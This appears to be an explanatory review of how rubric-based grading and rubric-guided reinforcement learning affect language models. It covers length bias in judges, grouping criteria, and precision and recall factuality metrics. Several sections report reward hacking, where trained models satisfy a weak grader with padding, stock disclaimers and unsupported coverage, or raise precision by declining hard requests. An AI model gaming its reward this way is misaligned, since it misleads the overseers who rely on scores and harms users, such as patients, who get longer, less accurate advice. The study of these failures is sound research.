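Across the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.71. Each writer's longer answers score higher because they contain more of what the question asks for. The wordy writer's answers are twice as long but average only one point higher, because they use more text to say the same things.

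Lin's explanation for the real results is that the judge gives points for the criteria an answer covers, and longer answers tend to cover more criteria when the writing style stays the same. This explanation also fits the clinical experiments, where asking for detail could lead a model to make more points as well as use more words.

But the comparison between the two models isn't a controlled test. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges slightly favored length, the two effects could cancel out. Padding the same answers, as in the earlier tests of judges, would show whether these judges favor length.

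Writing more can also raise a score less on examination questions than on HealthBench conversations. Lin's rubrics have at most four criteria, and most of the questions have an official answer. Once an answer contains everything the examiners wanted, more text can't raise its score. An answer to a patient's question about a headache is never complete in this way, and a rubric with 11 criteria gives added text more chances to meet one by luck.

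The official answer mattered more than the criteria. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and scoring levels but left the official answer where there was one, and the judges' reliability stayed about the same (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable). When Lin removed the official answer too, leaving the judges nothing to check an answer against, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100. Judges of open-ended explanations are usually in this position. The study had no human graders, so it didn't test whether the scores would match an examiner's.

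### What a length penalty can't correct

A length penalty discourages additions that earn few points for their length, and it removes part of a wordy model's advantage over a brief one. The speculative sentence in the earlier example added 0.85 points out of 100 on average. On HealthBench, the penalty is 0.60 points per 100 characters, so the sentence would still raise the score at 100 characters but lower it at 150.

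But the formula uses only the score and the number of characters, so it penalizes a false sentence exactly as much as a true one of the same length. In the hemophilia example, one criterion gives 8 points for a specific dose of the clotting factor. Suppose the right dose is 50 units per kilogram and the reply recommends 500. The extra zero adds one character, which lowers the score by about 0.008 points on HealthBench Hard. The criterion, as Ravichandran and colleagues print it, doesn't state the right dose, so the reply might get all 8 points if the grader misses the error.

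Rubric writers can reduce this risk by putting the correct dose in the criterion. Some rubrics also have a general criterion that the reply must be factually correct, but judges must then find the errors without help, and they often fail. A broad criterion also caps the total penalty for errors. If it is worth 5 points out of 40, a reply with one false claim loses the same 5 points as a reply with ten.

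The criteria themselves can also be wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, identifies an original criterion that penalizes good advice. The user has a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure, and a reply loses 8 points if it explains what to do while emergency services are on their way. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compares the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. Guidelines supported 881 of them, and most of the rest concerned non-clinical matters such as formatting, but 28 contradicted the guideline they were checked against. A reply that followed the guideline could lose points on those 28 criteria, whatever its length.

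## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

A rubric score that favors longer answers can mislead people who read a benchmark. It can do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the score rewards. Developers already train models with rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite technical reports which suggest that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, three large Chinese models, used rubric-like criteria in training.

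### From a rubric to a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps many times:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. Another language model, the grader, scores each answer with the prompt's rubric.
3. The rubric score becomes the answer's reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those with above-average rewards, and less likely to write answers like the rest.

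Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer only with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60. The last has an advantage of about +1.4, so the model learns to write more answers like it, even if the only difference is an extra sentence advising the reader to see a doctor. But the model gets no signal to avoid false statements that the rubric doesn't cover.

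### A grader that a model can fool

Reward hacking means raising the score a model is trained on while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can happen with a rubric. The grader can give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the grader can apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

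The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each subject had one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

On the untrained model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its mistakes were mostly giving credit when the panel's majority did not. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

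To see how much of the improvement was real, the researchers looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion that even one judge accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

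| Subject | Grader used in training | Exploitation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training under the weak grader, then, the medical model had mostly learned to satisfy GPT-4o-mini. The pattern also held for larger models. In weak-grader medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

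But the rate could rise without the model learning new ways to exploit the grader. If real improvements become rarer while the grader keeps making mistakes at the same pace, mistakes will make up more of the new credits. The panel's scores are better evidence. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training grader's reward kept rising almost to the end. The model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

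Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to diagnose all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three kinds of mistake help an answer that touches on many topics without stating exactly what the criteria require.

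Frontier judges are expensive to run throughout training, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that didn't require them. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same words without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model's ordinary answers become more like its rubric-guided ones. Under both weak graders, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, when the training reward gave no sign that training should stop.

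Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench Hard, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the model's answers rose to 72%, while the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. To counter this, the researchers leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. In science, the score then fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, instead of 21.5. The replication isn't fully independent, since both studies come largely from Scale AI and share an author.

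In all of these runs, researchers have to infer what the model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment that avoids this by planting known biases in the judge.

### When the grader is right and the answers still get worse

A stronger grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the same pairs without them.

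The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The researchers collected the same ratings for both models' answers to HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts: original | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
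| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Factual correctness could have fallen because the answers made more claims, even if each claim was as reliable as before. The rating scale counts errors, so an answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If an answer grows from 10 claims with one error to 30 claims with three errors, its precision stays at 90%, but its rating drops from 5 to 3.

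Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to the same prompts at different points in training. When answers met more of the rubric's criteria for including something, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). Counting errors is still defensible, because a patient who reads three false statements is worse off than one who reads one.

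The judges without rubrics weren't quite neutral, either. Their prompt told them to score an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is reasonable, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the training produced, so the 78.4% might have been lower with a plainer prompt.

What were the rubrics paying for? Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two broad types. Presence-based criteria are met by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. They carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria are met by avoiding an error or a fault, and they carried 8.6%. (The rest fitted neither type.)

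| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Specific factual statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer as a stock sentence. But the trained model also stated more of the facts the rubrics required, so some of the extra coverage was real.

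The researchers suggest that rubrics lean this way because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. They call their evidence for this explanation correlational, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. The HealthBench results don't fill that gap, because they come from the same trained model on a different test. HealthBench's criteria are more balanced (76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based), and the overall rating fell less there.

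The study is also limited because the researchers trained each configuration only once and used a panel of language models, although the panel's members agree with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Still, its results fit a pattern in *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which compares several rewards for the same starting models. When the reward was based only on a rubric, coverage rose sharply but grounding accuracy, which measures whether the answer's sentences have support, collapsed.

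### Easy points and critical ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but attributes it to how points are added up. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on the full HealthBench ("coverage") and on HealthBench Consensus ("appropriateness"), whose criteria were not used in training.

After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

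An invented rubric shows how addition could cause this. It has one critical criterion worth 5 points, such as telling the parent when to go to the hospital, and ten easy ones worth 1 point each, such as mentioning fluids, for a total of 15. Now suppose we group the critical criterion with four easy ones and award the group's 9 points only if all five are met. The other six still count separately.

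| What the answer contains | Points added up | Five criteria must hold together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten easy items, but not the critical one | 10/15 = 0.67 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| The critical item and its four companions | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Everything except one companion | 14/15 = 0.93 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With simple addition, the answer that never mentions the hospital scores higher than the one that does. Grouping reverses the order because the four companion items get no points without the critical item.

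The drawback, shown in the third row, is that an answer that leaves out one minor companion now scores no better than one that leaves out the hospital. Grouping also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. If the grader is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an answer that meets all five criteria will get credit for the group only 77% of the time.

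Before training anything, the researchers measured how much easy points are worth by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They did this with the reward calculated by ordinary addition, by grouping the original criteria, and by ProRubric, their own version of grouping.

| Edit to the answer | Added up | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
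| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the points are added up, a model gains much more by adding a name than it loses by deleting its most important advice. Grouping the points removes most of the gain from adding names. But deleting the key advice lowers the score only a little under any of the three scoring methods, perhaps because a group that has already failed can't lose more points.

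### What grouping recovers

ProRubric uses a language model to sort a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted a rubric of 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency care, possible causes, tests and clear communication. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes an answer fail the whole group. For example, an answer fails the emergency care group if it presents the situation as not urgent.

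The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with ProRubric and with several alternatives, three times each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
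| Added up, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 without losing coverage, but this was still far below the original model's 54.1. The order was the same for the 8-billion-parameter version, with 62.5 for the original model, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 after training on added-up criteria.

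Cutting the answers' length by 42% hardly changed appropriateness, and ProRubric did much better with answers longer than these shortened ones, so length alone can't explain the collapse. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at 3,000 characters.

It is more surprising that the heavier weights failed. In the invented rubric, tripling the critical criterion to 15 points would also fix the order, since an answer with the ten easy items would score 0.40 and one with the critical item and four easy ones would score 0.76. But a model that writes 12,000 characters can include everything and score 1.00 with any weights, and a parent may still not find the advice about the hospital. Grouping can't prevent that either, unless a failure clause or another criterion covers it.

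One result suggests that the rubrics did less harm when the researchers optimized the model less strongly for rubric scores. They also trained the model to imitate published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage rose too. The comparison isn't clean, because a better model may have written those answers, and imitation lowered the model's scores on medical and science exams. But it shows that choosing good answers with a rubric can work even when reinforcement learning on the same kind of rubric goes badly.

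### Writing got better

Medicine was the worst case. The study also trained models on science, dialogue and writing rubrics, then had two judges, who saw no rubric, compare each model with the original. The table gives the share of decided pairs that the original won. The last two columns give the change in appropriateness on a different test. That test used the same four general criteria in every subject: whether an answer puts the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids useless or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain.

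| Subject | Original preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Original preferred by GPT-5.6 Luna | Appropriateness after training on added-up criteria | Appropriateness after ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6 Luna was close to evenly split. Rubric training with plain addition therefore doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that a writing model may work new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

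In science, the two judges, DeepSeek and Luna, disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek nearly always chose the trained model when comparing whole answers, but when it checked the four criteria one at a time, it marked the same model down for useless and repeated material. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and completeness apparently outweighed the loss of focus in DeepSeek's overall choices but not in Luna's.

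The kind of criterion also matters. Many medical criteria give credit for mentioning an item, whereas a science criterion might require deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers, compared with 37 of 300 medical ones. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward in all four subjects, so even demanding criteria can encourage sprawling answers.

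### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out, while the ProRubric researchers blame adding up the scores for each criterion. The ProRubric study incidentally tests both explanations. In one run, the researchers still added up the scores but included one more criterion in every checklist, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

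| | Missing penalties | Additive scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | Errors and padding cost nothing because no criterion covers them | Easy criteria make up for a missed critical one |
| Remedy | Add criteria for faults | Make criteria count together |
| Appropriateness in medicine, starting from 26.0 | 34.2 with one added criterion | 34.9 with the original criteria grouped |

The two remedies, ProRubric and the added criterion, helped about equally, and using both together scored 43.1, higher than either alone. Each explanation probably accounts for part of the problem. As the researchers acknowledge, the added criterion has an unfair advantage because it asks for nearly the same thing as the test.

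The case for blaming addition rests mainly on the run that grouped the original criteria without rewording them. That run recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine but little in science. ProRubric isn't a pure test of grouping, because its failure clauses are new penalties (without them it scored 34.5). The run with one overall score isn't a pure test either, because a judge who marks a whole answer from 1 to 10 can take off points for faults that the checklist never mentions.

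Regrouping a rubric's criteria doesn't help if none of them covers the error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that planting errors in medical answers, including a dose a hundred times too high, can leave rubric scores unchanged.

Other researchers have changed how the points are added up. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, so that an answer gets no points for a step if it missed the prerequisite. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. In the invented rubric, the answer with ten easy items would then get 0 instead of 0.67. *CARE* (2026) adds new criteria against reward hacking and cancels the entire reward if an answer fails any of them.

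A veto can be too strict for the training algorithm. If all eight answers to a prompt fail the critical criterion, they all get zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. ProRubric had this problem when it merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing group. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then got the same reward. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was lower.

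### A rubric that made answers shorter

Many developers expect rubric training to produce longer answers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trains models to write research plans, treats longer plans as a natural effect of rubric rewards and penalizes any over 750 words.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Health-SCORE*. They condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones and had a language model pick those relevant to each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The reward is still a simple sum. An answer gains a point for each good criterion it meets and loses one for each bad one, and the total is divided by the number of criteria. But one of the 29 criteria is that the answer shouldn't invent clinical information, and another is that it shouldn't be long or redundant.

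| Training | Average length of final answer (tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' own criteria for each conversation | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

In one example, a user asked the model to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a standard medical note. The original Qwen3-32B added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model's shorter answer used only the facts the user had provided.

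Health-SCORE shows that adding up criteria doesn't have to lengthen answers, which somewhat supports the missing-penalties explanation. But the criterion against long answers can't fully explain the shorter answers, because the physicians' own rubrics also shortened answers a lot. The task probably matters too, since these prompts involved health data and documents, where a good answer often sticks to the information supplied, while an answer to a worried parent's open question can include almost anything. The researchers also put the criteria in the model's prompt during training and used a penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior.

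They warn that shorter answers don't rule out reward hacking. A model can still learn stock phrases and unnecessary disclaimers, or concentrate on whatever the judge detects most easily, while neglecting clinical details that no criterion mentions.

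## What goes wrong when only correctness is scored?

To avoid rewarding long, error-prone answers, graders can score only whether an answer's claims are true. But a model can then raise its score by leaving things out, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Checks of this kind measure truth, or support by a source document. They don't measure whether an explanation reports the model's real reasons.

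### Checking a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a method that many later metrics follow. They split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, and check every one against a source that readers trust:

FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the text

Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported averaged 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Checking single facts gives a finer result than judging whole sentences, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

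FActScore measures precision but not recall, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is precise but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The score also doesn't show large differences in how much models write. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored about 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46. Alpaca's biographies therefore had roughly 7 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones, while Vicuna's had 18 and 27. Some readers would prefer the shorter biographies and others the longer ones.

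A model can improve its score by declining difficult requests and by stopping early. The average score leaves out refusals, and ChatGPT refused 14% of the requests for biographies. Its precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, so refusing to write about the obscure ones would raise its average score a lot. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score. By default, their software also lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

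An answer can meet a minimum number of facts by stating obvious ones. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. They instead count only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other. This makes padding with trivial facts much less useful, but an answer with one informative fact can still score 100%.

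Selecting answers for precision can make a model's answers less detailed. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each question and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

### Cases where every relevant fact is known

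Measuring what an answer leaves out requires a list of what it should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing, where a program can derive such lists from public timing data. To explain a driver's tyre strategy, for example, a model should give the number of pit stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. The models explain a racing team's decisions rather than their own, and Santillana uses "faithfulness" to mean that the timing data supports the explanation.

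The benchmark has 7,253 cases from 157 races, with questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Santillana compared six large models on a sample of 207 cases. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data. These are the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
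| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

If only precision were scored, Claude would rank last, even though it had the highest F1. Grok would rank first, despite covering only 46% of the relevant facts and having the lowest F1. Grok's ranks depend on small differences, since its precision was only 0.001 above GPT-5.5's and the five lowest F1 scores are within 0.04 of each other. Claude's lead in F1 is much larger.

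Grok's last place is also specific to Portuguese. In English it covered 84% of the facts and had the highest F1, at 0.86. The English comparison is uneven, though, because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the prompts for Grok and DeepSeek. In Spanish, Claude was again the least precise model but had the highest F1. The rankings by precision and by F1 differed in all three languages.

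It isn't clear why Grok covered so much less in Portuguese. The extractor found 8.9 claims per explanation in English and 4.3 in Portuguese, so either Grok wrote less or the extractor missed more. Santillana reports that failed extractions briefly reversed one ranking until rescoring fixed it, and no human has checked the extractor's work.

A test of the prompt raises the same doubt. When Santillana told five of the models in English to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Santillana concludes that the wording of the question didn't cause the models' low coverage. But most of the fall came from Grok, which went from 0.84 to 0.27, while the average for the other four hardly changed. It would be odd for a model to cover so much less because someone asked it to cover everything.

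A second experiment, on weather forecasts, gives a clearer example. In English, DeepSeek was the least precise of five models, at 0.86, but it covered 85% of the facts in the weather records. The other four had precision above 0.91 but covered only about half the facts.

Even with a complete list, precision covers only the kinds of claims the checker checks. One model's explanation of a defensive move named Verstappen as a teammate and credited the move with a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the model's input data, but the checker had no category for such claims, so the explanation got a perfect precision score.

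### Ten relevant facts

Suppose a question has ten relevant facts, and three models answer it.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two claims, both true and relevant | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Ten claims, eight of them true and relevant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Twenty-five claims: all ten facts and fifteen falsehoods | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Scoring only precision ranks the answer that says almost nothing first, though most readers would probably prefer the one with eight facts and two mistakes. F1 ranks that answer first, while recall alone ranks the mostly false one first.

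An answer that states all ten facts and adds thirty true but irrelevant claims still has an F1 of 1 if precision counts only truth, because precision is 40/40 and recall is 10/10. But the reader has to find the ten useful facts among forty claims. If a claim must be both true and relevant to count, precision falls to 10/40 and F1 to 0.40.

Chen and colleagues saw this problem in training. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of their model answered that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They later compared several rewards by measuring how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

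| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the most precise and most detailed answers, but the judge rated them lowest. The researchers found that the model had added general facts that had little to do with the question. Their relevance term fixed this but slightly lowered precision. The term is a broad measure, however, because it relies on a model's judgment of whether the new answer is better overall than the original model's.

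The precision reward didn't shorten answers here, perhaps because it divides the number of supported facts by one more than the total number of claims. A single true claim scores 1/2, while fifty true claims score 50/51, or about 0.98. Both would score 1 under ordinary precision.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, make relevance part of precision by counting a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. A rubric helps decide which sentences are necessary. Each criterion in it has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence that is the only one to address two criteria gets 2, while three sentences that share a single criterion get 1/3 each. A language model then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

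This penalizes repetition as well as digression, sometimes too heavily. If the threshold is 0.5, none of the three repetitive sentences counts as necessary, although deleting all of them would remove the point they make. Necessity is also hard to judge. The smaller models that the researchers considered as graders agreed only moderately with stronger models on necessity, but agreed more on factual correctness.

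Still, the combined score worked much better than coverage alone as a training reward. Ryu and colleagues used the same medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues to train one model for coverage alone and another for coverage and precision. GPT-5.4 preferred the coverage-only model's answers to the untrained model's in 10.6% of cases, and the second model's answers to the untrained model's in 68.0%. Coverage was similar, and the second model's answers were much shorter.

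### Ways of joining precision and coverage

F1 needs a list of relevant facts, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a complete one isn't feasible for open-ended questions. Wei and colleagues proposed a shortcut in 2024, which *VERISCORE* (2024) adopted. It replaces the list with a target number of facts, K:

recall at K = supported facts / K, with a maximum of 1

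F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision. The cap removes the reward for adding facts beyond K, but the score doesn't depend on what the facts are about. With K set to 10, ten true statements about immigration law would get a perfect score on the question about Leon Wildes.

K is also hard to choose. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of facts in the tested models' own answers, so if all the models leave out half of what matters, K will be too low to reveal it. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants.

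Another option is to multiply source support by recall. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) does this for a small laptop model that writes research summaries with citations. Source support is the share of cited claims that the cited paper backs up. Recall is the share of the right papers that the summary cites, so it counts papers rather than facts. Chaganti tested several ways of repairing a finished summary, including dropping every unsupported claim. The F1 column below is the harmonic mean of the reported averages for source support and recall.

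| Version of the summary | Source support | Recall | Product | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 | 0.41 |
| Unsupported claims dropped | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 | 0.38 |

Judged by source support alone, the repaired summaries appear dramatically better. But they cite fewer of the right papers, so the product rises only slightly and F1 falls. F1 is a harmonic mean, which penalizes an imbalance between its parts more heavily than the product does, so here too the reader needs to see both parts.

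The LiveRAG challenge, a 2025 contest for systems that search documents before answering, used a harmonic mean with a limit on length. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, describe how 25 teams answered 500 questions each within two hours. A language-model judge split each reference answer into claims and sorted them into direct, useful and useless ones. A team's coverage depended mostly on the direct claims, with a deduction for contradicting any direct or useful claim. The judge also sorted the claims in the team's own answer to compute

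relatedness = direct claims / (direct claims + useless claims)

The "correctness" score was the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, so irrelevant padding lowered it. But relatedness doesn't depend on truth. A false claim that addressed the question could raise relatedness, and it lowered coverage only if it contradicted the reference answer.

The organizers scored source support separately and ranked teams by correctness on their leaderboards. One team came sixth in its session with a source support score of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had heavily cut and summarized the passages it retrieved, so the low score doesn't mean its answers were false.

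Teams could write as much as they liked, but the judge read only the first 300 words, to save money. Within that limit, a useless sentence takes the place of a useful one, as it does in highlights of a fixed length. Anything past the limit doesn't affect the score, so a rambling answer loses nothing if its best facts come first. The automatic scores correlated well with people's combined ratings of the 13 leading teams (0.88), but less well with their ratings of relatedness (0.60).

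### Building a list of missing facts

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, build the list from background texts, such as search results for the question. They assume that these texts contain all the key information, along with some that is irrelevant. The score is

covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

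They tried three ways of finding the covered and missing facts:

- **Comparing statements:** A language model splits the answer and the texts into single statements, discards irrelevant ones from the texts, and compares the rest in pairs. The answer covers a fact if one of its statements implies it.
- **Asking questions:** A language model writes questions about the content of the answer and the texts, answers them from each source separately, and compares the results.
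- **Asking directly:** A language model reads everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts.

The first method requires many comparisons, for example 4,450 when the answer has 20 statements and the texts have 50. It was also the least accurate. When the researchers checked 50 outputs of each method by hand, 48% were fully correct for comparing statements, 66% for asking questions and 88% for asking directly. Comparing statements two at a time removes context that a model may need to match them.

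Asking directly wasn't always best, however. On a second dataset with longer texts, it sometimes failed to match facts that the answer had worded differently, and the question method did better with three of the five judge models. Its accuracy also depended much less on which model was used.

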